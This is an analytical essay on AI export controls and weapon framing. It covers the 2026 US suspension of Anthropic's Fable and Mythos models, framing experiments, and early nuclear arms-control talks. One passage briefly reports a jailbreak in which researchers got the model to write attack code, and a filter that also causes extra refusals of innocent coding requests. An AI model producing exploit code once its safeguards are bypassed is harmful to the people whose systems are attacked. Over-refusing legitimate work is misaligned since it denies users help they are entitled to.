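The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers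 to require a licence for every foreigner.

It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an "export". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user receives the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers set during training.

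The department would most likely reply that a rival can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed in court. The regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

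Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger specifically. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same attack code. Anthropic has a stake in these findings, but they are specific enough for others to check.

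The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, puts the list at about 100 American operators of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" in his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

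On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, only a set of American organisations had Mythos back, and Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over its other partners at home and abroad. On 1 July the company said access to both models was restored, but it didn't specify whether this included the foreign partners. Foreign access to Mythos, the stronger model, therefore still depended on Washington's consent after the licence requirement ended.

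Axios reported uncertainty among allied governments whose cyber capabilities had suffered when they lost the models, and Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, described the order as "sending ripples across the globe" while the G7 countries were meeting. Such alarm is weaker evidence of lasting damage than a change in policy would be, and the controls ended before any foreign government could have built a substitute for the models.

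The order also made safety cooperation harder. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. As worded, the licence requirement applied to the institute as much as to a hostile intelligence service, so joint testing with a close ally would have needed Lutnick's permission.

### Did weapon language cause the order?

Ratcliffe made the comparison with "digital nuclear weapons" on the day the controls ended, 18 days after they began, so it cannot have caused them. But people were already describing the model as a weapon before the controls began. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) used the nuclear comparison nine days after Mythos Preview appeared, though Krishnan was writing as a commentator, not an official.

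The clearest example from inside the administration's circle is a 13 June post defending the order by David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and the co-chair of his science advisory council. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition. He also claimed that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. The word "cyberweapon" appears in neither of Anthropic's two statements on the order, although the company did propose grading jailbreaks partly by their "ease of weaponization".

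Sacks was justifying a decision that Lutnick had already made, so his words show how the administration's allies defended the order but only suggest how officials reached it. The legal grounds are better evidence because they were part of the decision. By citing the danger from foreign military intelligence, Lutnick gave legal form to the view of AI as a rival's weapon without using the word "weapon".

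Other explanations compete with the language:

- Suspicion of China. One unnamed source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having reached Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.
- An earlier dispute over foreign partners. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays an anonymously sourced Washington Post report that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company which officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic later withdrew the company's access.
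- Political hostility. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection.

If the Korean story is accurate, fear of a leak to a rival can stop a government from sharing a model even with an ally.

Washington might have acted the same way even if nobody had called Mythos a weapon, since a tool that finds unknown software flaws and writes the code to exploit them would worry a government anyway. But the government imposed no such order on the other models that, by Anthropic's account, could do everything in the Amazon report, which suggests that Mythos's reputation influenced the decision. Anthropic had helped create that reputation in April by announcing that the model was too dangerous to release. Officials could reply that the same jailbreak is more worrying in Fable than in a weaker model, because Fable has Mythos's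 abilities behind its safeguards and a broader jailbreak might unlock them.

The theory's predictions about institutions were only moderately accurate. The defence and intelligence agencies did not take over, at least formally. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but a private letter to a company does not require their approval. The Pentagon therefore had less formal say over an order issued for national security reasons than it has over a routine licence. Kessler gave the job of assessing the risk to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

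The prediction about secrecy is better supported. The public learned the text of the June letter because Bloomberg published it four days later. According to Anthropic, the letter did not specify the security concern, though the company reviewed the evidence with officials over the following weeks. The secrecy did not require classification because letters of this kind are already confidential.

The order was far stricter than the light-touch regulation that Abiri expects race talk to produce, but it was no more like ordinary law. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said that, after the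 Anthropic episode, companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. He expected more rules on releasing frontier models, though he told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Talk of an AI race discourages binding rules on developers, while treating AI as a weapon led to a ban at a few hours' notice. In both cases, the government decided without a public process in which foreign customers, independent engineers or other governments could have argued for narrower terms.

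### Which benefits weapon-style controls block

A 2025 report by Claire Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, groups the ways to share AI's benefits internationally into three categories: sharing the resources needed to develop AI, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money made from them. The table divides these categories further because export controls affect each part differently.

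| Form of sharing | What the recipient gets | What weapon-style controls do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | Answers from a model that the developer runs, monitors and can switch off | The June order blocked it for almost all foreigners |
| Open weights | A copy of the model to run, alter and keep | Controls work only before publication, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Computing power | Advanced chips, or time on a data centre's chips | Licences restrict chip sales; the reasoning behind the June order could extend to cloud services |
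| Training and know-how | The skills to build and adapt models | The rules can stop foreigners from learning controlled technology, even inside the United States; general education is unaffected |
| Revenue | A share of profits or taxes | Export controls leave payments alone, but a company that loses foreign customers has less to share |

The June order blocked the form of sharing that is easiest to supervise. Anthropic could watch how customers used Fable, kept their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and could cut anyone off. A developer can do none of this after publishing a model's weights, yet American export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation. A foreign company that lost Fable could still get some of the benefits of AI from a freely downloadable model with weaker safeguards, but Washington would lose sight of how the company used it.

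Computing power has a longer history of controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes the move as coming "with remarkably little media attention", shortly before ChatGPT made AI a mainstream topic. One of the most important limits on access to AI therefore did not require a public campaign likening AI to nuclear weapons.

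In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports country by country and put controls on the weights of advanced models. Many of the capped countries were not US rivals. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, complaining that it had "stifled American innovation".

The same administration then made it easier to sell chips to China. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. In January 2026, the Commerce Department adopted a policy of reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must show that American customers will not face shortages, that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips, and that the buyer has adequate security procedures. The department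 still presumes refusal for Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

In January the US government was willing to license powerful AI chips for sale to China, its main rival, but in June it cut Canadians off from a chatbot. The view that Washington withholds AI because it sees AI as a weapon doesn't explain the chip sales. The obvious explanations are commercial interest and the belief that Chinese companies will become less dangerous competitors if they depend on American hardware. Enforcement has been uneven too. S&P Global cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that BIS had added no organisation to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

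### The case for controlling access

Some access does transfer dangerous capability. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to play down the danger in June, yet it still describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown doubts the legal reach of the order but accepts that the government's finding of risk had a factual basis in the public record. The worry about distillation is not a pretext, since Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by querying them systematically.

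Defenders can also argue that controls make sharing politically possible. Governments would hardly have accepted the release of an unrestricted Mythos to everyone, but Anthropic could offer the same underlying model worldwide as Fable 5 once safeguards blocked its most dangerous uses. After the Amazon report, the company trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted its order. The filter also causes more refusals of innocent coding requests, but that is a much smaller loss to users than having no access. Supervised exports of civilian nuclear technology similarly give access in exchange for accepting controls.

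This defence works best for controls that depend on what a person does with a model. A filter that refuses to build a chain of attacks treats programmers in Nairobi and Chicago alike. But the June order sorted people by nationality, and the exemption two weeks later favoured organisations that the US government had picked from operators of US infrastructure. A Kenyan hospital with the same need to defend its computers had no published test it could try to pass.

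Policy Pulse compares the episode with a dispute over the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members agreed to control software designed for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording was broad enough to stop them from warning foreign colleagues about flaws. In 2017 the members kept the controls but exempted two defensive uses, disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyberattacks.

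AI has no equivalent exemption. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so developers would know in advance which models need a licence. Foreign customers would gain at least as much. A ministry or hospital that builds its services on an American model now has to allow for the chance that the US government will suddenly cut off access, and that risk makes access less valuable even while the model is running.

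## What experiments show about framing and support for cooperation

Researchers can test whether weapon language makes people less willing to cooperate by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of AI and then asking everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must have caused the difference.

No experiment appears to have compared people who read that AI is a weapon with people who read a neutral description of the same systems. The available experiments are all indirect. A few concern conflict between the United States and China over AI, while others use hostile language about a country or an institution, or test how labels affect the way people play games and their opinions about crime.

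### Three articles about an arms race

The closest substitute is a survey experiment that Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Center for the Governance of AI. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. All respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command.

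A control group of about 500 people then went straight to the questions. The others each read one of three short articles:

- The nationalist article reported calls for much more American investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a US security official compared "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project" with America's success in the nuclear competition.
- The war-risk article warned that both countries might rush out military AI they could not control, causing accidents that could involve nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
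- The common-humanity article began with the same warning, word for word. It ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

Everyone then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

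| Group | More military AI: agree | More military AI: disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Cooperate with China: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk article had an effect that Zhang and Dafoe could distinguish from chance, and only on answers about military spending. They write that it reduced agreement by 27 per cent, but the share of people who agreed fell by just three percentage points. The 27 per cent is probably a relative fall in the average score, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Leaving out people who answered "don't know", the published percentages imply that the average was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 among those who read the article. That is a fall of roughly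 31 per cent, which is close to the reported figure but does not match it exactly. The effect was small, and most of it came from more people disagreeing.

The nationalist article comes closest to rival-weapon framing, because it likens China's AI programme to the building of the bomb. Its readers were slightly less supportive of cooperation, as the critics would predict, but a gap of three points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. On the same −2 to +2 scale, their support was 0.11 points lower than the control group's, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.16. The article may therefore have reduced support modestly or not at all, but it is unlikely to have reduced it by much more than a quarter of a point.

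The experiment gives only limited support to shared-hazard framing. The warning about war made people less eager to arm, but not noticeably more eager to cooperate. Oddly, only one of the two articles with the same account of the danger had an effect. Perhaps Musk's talk of a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful remark cancelled out the warning. The result could also be due to chance. Comparing each of three articles with the control group on two statements makes six comparisons, and if none of the articles had any effect, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time.

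A bigger problem is that the control group had also read about an AI arms race and autonomous weapons, so Zhang and Dafoe compared some arms-race language with more of it. If the opening prompt lowered support for cooperation, it did so in all four groups, and the experiment could not detect the effect.

The second statement also combined two kinds of cooperation, giving joint work between American and Chinese laboratories and common safety standards as examples. Common standards are safety cooperation, but joint research comes close to benefit-sharing because it would spread know-how. Someone who wanted the standards but not the joint research could not say so.

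Perhaps the most useful finding is that people did not treat arming and cooperating as opposites, although a state in the race games must choose one or the other. The correlation between people's answers to the two statements was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. It was somewhat stronger, at −0.12, among people who had read the war-risk article, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* to the report. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone warning the public about an arms race has to explain that military investment may make cooperation less likely.

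If that is right, weapon language might raise support for military AI without reducing support for a treaty. A politician could then find voters willing to back both, at least until the other country refused to sign without limits on military AI.

### Imagining a crisis

Two informal projects tested a more frightening message. In the first, 42 members of an online community interested in AI risk estimated how likely the United States and China were to take four cooperative steps in the next hundred years. Before estimating, about half imagined being the US president during a crisis in which China was about to hand control of its systems, including its armed forces, to a rapidly self-improving AI. In the scenario, every adviser recommended an immediate military strike.

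People who had faced this choice gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the other group did. They put the chance of an agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI at 48 per cent, compared with 39 per cent. For moving most AI research into a jointly monitored international project, the figures were 20 and 13 per cent. A test that combined all four questions gave a p-value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

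The scenario vividly presents AI as a rival's weapon, yet the estimates went up. But these were forecasts, and a person can expect a crisis to frighten governments into an agreement without supporting that agreement. There were also few participants, and they came from a community that already thinks a lot about AI catastrophes.

The second project consisted of two experiments, with 39 and 40 people, on what Americans wanted. In one, participants answered questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. The other reused the strike scenario. Neither significantly changed support for cooperation, but with about 20 people in each group, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Support also had little room to rise, because average agreement that no single country should have sole control was already above 6 on a seven-point scale. Most people would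 probably say the same about sole control of almost anything, so the high average is weak evidence of enthusiasm for any particular agreement.

In the strike experiment, 90 per cent of conservatives authorised the attack, compared with 20 per cent of liberals, but the two groups' support for cooperation did not differ significantly. The sample of forty people is too small to settle much, but the result fits the near-zero correlation in Zhang and Dafoe's much larger sample. Some people seem willing both to attack a rival and to support a joint project with it.

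### Hostile language about a country or an institution

Larger experiments on other topics have found clearer damage to cooperation. Ghosn and Bayram (2025) asked in *The cost of dehumanization* whether politicians who have vilified an enemy can later win support for working with it. An American leader who had spent years describing AI as China's weapon would face a similar problem in winning support for a treaty.

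YouGov recruited 1,000 Americans for the experiment in October and November 2018. Participants read about the threat from the terrorist group Islamic State and learned that the heads of the US military and the CIA thought the United States needed to work with Iran to defeat it. They also read that a fictional senator, John Ramsey, had changed his mind and now agreed. Some learned only that he had previously opposed cooperating with Iran "under any circumstances". Others read that he had called Iran's rulers a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared an agreement with them to one with the devil. Ramsey was a Republican in some versions and a Democrat in others.

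Everyone then rated cooperation with Iran from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). When Ramsey was a Republican, the average was 2.85 if he had only refused to cooperate and 2.45, just below the midpoint of 2.5, if he had also used the dehumanizing image. The estimated chance that someone would strongly support cooperation fell from 20 to 9 per cent. It was 13 per cent when a Democrat had used the image.

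Ramsey rejected cooperation in every version, so Ghosn and Bayram could separate the effect of the insult from the effect of the policy. That makes the design good for showing that hostile words can do harm beyond the position they express. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. In the insult, Ramsey attacked the character of Iran's rulers and called agreements with them evil. Someone who compares an AI model to a nuclear weapon is not necessarily saying either thing about China. The insult also made cooperation less popular, but about 64 per cent of the whole sample still supported working with Iran, even though half had read the insult.

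Ghosn and Bayram's explanation does apply to a rival described as dangerous. They argue that people with a fixed image of an enemy attribute its hostile acts to its nature and its friendly acts to circumstances. They cite a 1990 study in which Americans liked a disarmament plan better when they believed it came from Ronald Reagan rather than Mikhail Gorbachev. A Chinese proposal for AI safety could lose American support in the same way, whatever its terms.

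In *Angry Rhetoric*, Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo found that tone matters even when the facts and the target stay the same. They gave people a short statement about American dissatisfaction with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In one version, recent US presidents had expressed "concern" and "worries" about the organisation, and in the other "fury" and "outrage". The versions were otherwise identical, and both said the presidents had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body.

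The angrier words reduced support for the WTO by 0.12 points on a five-point scale among 1,027 members of the American public surveyed in September 2022. Among 126 US policymakers surveyed that winter, support fell by 0.30 points. The larger drop surprised Brutger and colleagues, who had expected policymakers to have firmer opinions. Because the policymaker sample was small, the true effect on that group could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half a point, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

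This result is still valuable because it undermines the idea that strong language sways only ordinary voters. The officials held senior posts in offices dealing with trade, security or policy development, but they were answering a survey with nothing at stake. An official preparing for a negotiation would have briefings, instructions and colleagues to argue with, any of which might weaken the effect of two words.

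These experiments used different scales, so the table below shows each change as a fraction of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers.

| Experiment | Wording compared | Change in average answer | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, public | War-risk article or no article | 0.19 less support for military AI | 5% |
| Ghosn and Bayram, public | Republican's insult or plain refusal | 0.40 less support for cooperation | 13% |
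| Brutger and colleagues, public | Angry or worried words | 0.12 less support for the WTO | 3% |
| Brutger and colleagues, officials | Angry or worried words | 0.30 less support for the WTO | 8% |

The comparison is crude, since a step on one scale may not mean the same as a step on another. Still, a single exposure to the harshest language, which had the largest effect, moved the average by only about an eighth of the scale.

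Brutger and colleagues also distinguish anger from fear. They cite psychological research in which anger makes people more certain and readier to punish whoever they blame, while fear makes them less certain and more cautious. The two versions of weapon framing could therefore push opinion in opposite directions, since rival-weapon framing gives people someone to blame and shared-hazard framing mostly gives them something to fear. However, the WTO experiment only compared anger with milder criticism and did not test the effect of fear.

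They expect angry language to work best when people have weak opinions about an institution, its rules are hard to understand, and speakers can plausibly blame it for some harm. The first two conditions probably hold for international AI governance. But AI has no equivalent of the WTO for voters to resent, so any anger would more likely be directed at the rival country, as it was in the Iran experiment.

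Bad news may do more than security labels to make people see trade as a threat. *Trading with China, Is It Really a Security Issue?* (Park and Kinne, 2022), a preliminary draft, reports two experiments on what leads Americans to see trade as a threat to national security. The participants were students at the University of California, Davis. The possible causes tested included politicians calling trade with China a security threat, tariffs that the government justified on security grounds, and news that China was closing the gap in power. In the initial results, news about the power gap had the strongest effect. Merely mentioning the economic drawbacks of trade led some students to see a security issue even when the partner was Canada.

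Student samples and early results are reasons for caution, and Park and Kinne measured fear of trade, not willingness to cooperate. Still, the ranking supports the sceptics who think interests matter more than vocabulary. If it holds for AI, a report that Chinese models have caught up with American ones could alarm people more than a speech comparing those models to bombs. The American public was receptive to such reports as early as 2018. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 45 per cent rated China's AI research as above average and 36 per cent rated American research that way, although slightly more people named the United States than China as the best in the world.

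### The same game under two names

In laboratory games, people choose whether to cooperate themselves, rather than saying what somebody else should do, as they would in an opinion survey. The name of the game alone can affect their choice.

In the best-known example, Stanford students played a prisoner's dilemma with the same rules and payoffs under one of two names (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, *The Name of the Game*, 2004). Experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" for some pairs and the "Community Game" for others. At the start, about a third of players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game.

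Dormitory staff had picked out the students in advance as especially likely to cooperate or to defect. These reputations were almost useless for predicting how the students would play, and the staff badly underestimated the effect of the game's name. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, gave similar results.

The name "Community" might have made people want to cooperate, or it might have made them expect their partner to. Many people will cooperate if they think the other person will, even when they could earn more by defecting. For them, the prisoner's dilemma is in effect an assurance game, so changing their expectations is enough to change their move.

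Tore Ellingsen and three co-authors separated these explanations in *Social Framing Effects* (2012). As before, players cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The researchers then had the players move in turn, so that the second player knew what the first had done. If the name had created a desire to cooperate, its effect should have persisted, but it disappeared. It also disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own move. The researchers concluded that such labels change players' beliefs about each other, not their preferences.

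Weapon language could plausibly undermine cooperation, as its critics claim. If two governments hear AI described as a weapon, each may expect less restraint from the other, even though neither has changed its aims. That can start a race if trust was already barely enough to sustain restraint. The effect also depends on the audience, since a public speech comparing AI to a bomb might change a rival's expectations but a private briefing would not.

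The label stopped mattering once players could see what their partner had done. This suggests that, if governments are at all similar, inspections would remove much of the effect of hostile language.

Governments know more about each other than these students knew about their partners. The name of the game was one of the few clues the students had, while the United States and China have decades of experience with each other and intelligence agencies that study what the other is doing. One more alarming word adds little to what they already know. It could matter more on questions where neither side has much evidence, such as whether the other would stop short of building superintelligence.

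### Crime as a beast or a virus

Weapon language is often a metaphor, and other researchers have struggled to reproduce the result of the most famous experiment on metaphors in politics. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how to reduce crime in a fictional city. Everyone saw the same crime statistics, but some read that crime was a "beast" preying on the city and others that it was a "virus" infecting it. People who read about a beast were more likely than those who read about a virus to propose catching and punishing criminals, and less likely to propose social reforms. Few of them thought the metaphor had influenced them.

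In four follow-up experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers found no such effect on views of crime policy, which weakens the case that the word "weapon" might turn people towards secrecy and military control of AI. Unlike the original study, the experiments included a version of the text without either metaphor, and two of them measured people's opinions before they read it. Support for enforcement rose after people read about crime, whichever version they read.

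Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphors again had an effect. They argued that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, so researchers needed up-to-date measures of which policies people associate with each metaphor. It seems that metaphors sometimes influence policy opinions, but that the effect is fragile and depends on the details.

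In the follow-up experiments, reading about crime in any terms made people favour tougher enforcement. Reading about the dangers of AI might similarly make people want more control over it, with or without a weapon metaphor. An experiment would need a neutral text about the same dangers to isolate the metaphor's effect, and Zhang and Dafoe did not have one.

### What people want before anyone tries to persuade them

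The effect of a message depends partly on where opinion starts. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They used people's choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

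Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but only about a quarter as strongly. The public may therefore support cooperation on safety mainly because it wants safety, and care much less about cooperation itself. A politician who promised equally safe AI through national rules might not lose many votes.

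The preference for international rules was also missing in the two leading AI powers, where it would matter most. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Americans and Chinese people may be protecting their countries' competitive position, as people sometimes do on trade and the environment. That resembles the concern for relative gains that theorists attribute to states. But the survey cannot show whether years of talk about an AI race produced this concern, because everyone in a country had lived through the same politics.

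In a comparison that comes close to the question of weapon language, people in the survey considered rules for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They modestly preferred international rules for the first two and preferred them more strongly for warfare. People seem more inclined to want countries to govern AI together when they think about it as an actual weapon, which is some evidence against the view that military associations make people less open to cooperation.

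However, this comparison changed the technology as well as the wording. Someone may want a treaty on AI in warfare because armies fight across borders, but still regard a civilian chatbot as a national matter. To test weapon framing, a researcher would have to ask about the same general-purpose model in both cases and call it a weapon in only one. Respondents also read a balanced account of benefits and risks before they chose, which an audience at a political speech seldom gets.

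People who saw AI as risky preferred safety over innovation more strongly than others did. This is consistent with the hope that warnings build support for safety rules, but it is a correlation, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether making people more worried changed their preferences. The people with a stronger preference for international rules were those who already favoured international collaboration on global problems, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty.

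A 2018 survey of Americans suggests why speakers compare AI to nuclear weapons. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to judge the impact of 15 global risks. Weapons of mass destruction ranked highest, with an average rating of "severe". The harmful consequences of AI ranked second from bottom, a little above "moderate". If people accept the comparison, it therefore moves AI from near the bottom of the public's list to the top.

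The same survey offers some evidence that many Americans in 2018 might have been reassured if security agencies such as the military had taken over AI policy. About half the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public interest, about the same as for university researchers and more than for the federal government.

They were less confident about joint action with China. On average they put the chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values at 48 per cent. The published answers imply about 43 per cent for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. As the critics would expect, cooperation seemed a little less likely when the subject was a weapon. But here too the two questions were about different things, and a ban is a more demanding form of cooperation than work on safety.

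### Experiments that are still missing

A direct test would give people the same facts about the same AI model and change only the description. One group might read about "an advanced AI model" and others about "a digital weapon that China could use against us" or "a hazard as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, whoever builds it". The test would measure support separately for safety inspections, binding limits, selling access to allies and sharing know-how with poorer countries. No existing experiment compares describing AI as a rival's weapon with describing it as a shared hazard, and none measures support for benefit-sharing by itself. The claim that weapon language makes countries less willing to share AI is therefore almost untested, even among ordinary Americans.

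Chinese readers are the most important audience missing from this research. The critics worry that the Chinese government hears a threat when American officials talk about AI as a weapon, but apart from the games and the crime stories, every experiment on hostile wording described here used American participants or American examples of hostility. Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that they planned to survey people in China about cooperation with the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg have since shown that researchers can question a large Chinese sample about AI regulation, so a similar survey could include an American official's speech and test its effect. Chinese citizens do not set their government's policy, however, and some might hesitate to give a pollster a political opinion.

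Negotiators are harder to recruit for studies than members of either public. Brutger and colleagues persuaded 126 American officials to take part in a survey, which suggests that similar work on AI is possible. A more realistic study would have serving or retired diplomats negotiate a mock agreement after reading briefings that either did or did not describe AI as a weapon. Comparing the agreements would show whether weapon language changes the terms they accept, and whether it leads them to demand tougher inspections instead of walking away.

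Researchers would also need to measure opinion more than once. People in these surveys typically read one short text and answered within minutes, while real audiences hear AI compared to a weapon repeatedly and also hear others dispute the comparison. Repetition could make the effects larger and rebuttals could cancel them, so even a well-designed study of a single article would not show how years of such language affect opinion.

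## What weapons treaties achieved on safety and on sharing

Diplomats have negotiated for generations over technologies that everyone agreed were weapons or could become them. Governments have signed a major treaty on each of nuclear, biological and chemical technology, and all three treaties include a promise to share the technology. We would expect few such treaties, and no promises to share, if describing a technology as a weapon reliably closed off cooperation. This record is a rougher test than an experiment, because we can't see how negotiations would have gone if the atomic bomb had been described differently in 1946. But it covers officials with real stakes who had heard the weapon description for years, and the experiments don't. Governments have kept their promises to share much less well than they have kept the bans.

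### The plan to abolish the bomb

Fear of the bomb led governments to take very ambitious proposals seriously. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share the basic science of atomic energy with every country. They would withhold the industrial know-how until safeguards existed, because much of it was also needed to make bombs. The United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to devise those safeguards. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, worry about military uses already dominated the discussion and drew attention away from ways to share industrial knowledge. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) finds that AI's benefits have similarly received less attention in international governance than its dangers.

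A group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the most detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946. They thought inspectors alone could never make countries safe, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run every plant with a military use and do its own research, even on weapons. It would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which supposedly could not be used in bombs. The plan's offer of safe sharing depended on this kind of denaturing, which experts then believed in but which is technically impossible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

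No other weapon of the 1940s inspired proposals like this. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the interest in them partly to a widespread belief that the next major war would destroy cities. They also cite the shock of the Second World War, enthusiasm for new international bodies, and lobbying by scientists.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American plan, and let him change it. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan had deliberately left out penalties so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would scrap its own bombs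 only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, compared the proposal to a card game. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Under his plan, the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept Baruch's plan from going further.

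Baruch's rhetoric contributed to the failure of the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his public insistence on abolishing the veto left him little room to compromise, even though critics such as Dean Acheson pointed out that a veto would hardly matter once a treaty had broken down.

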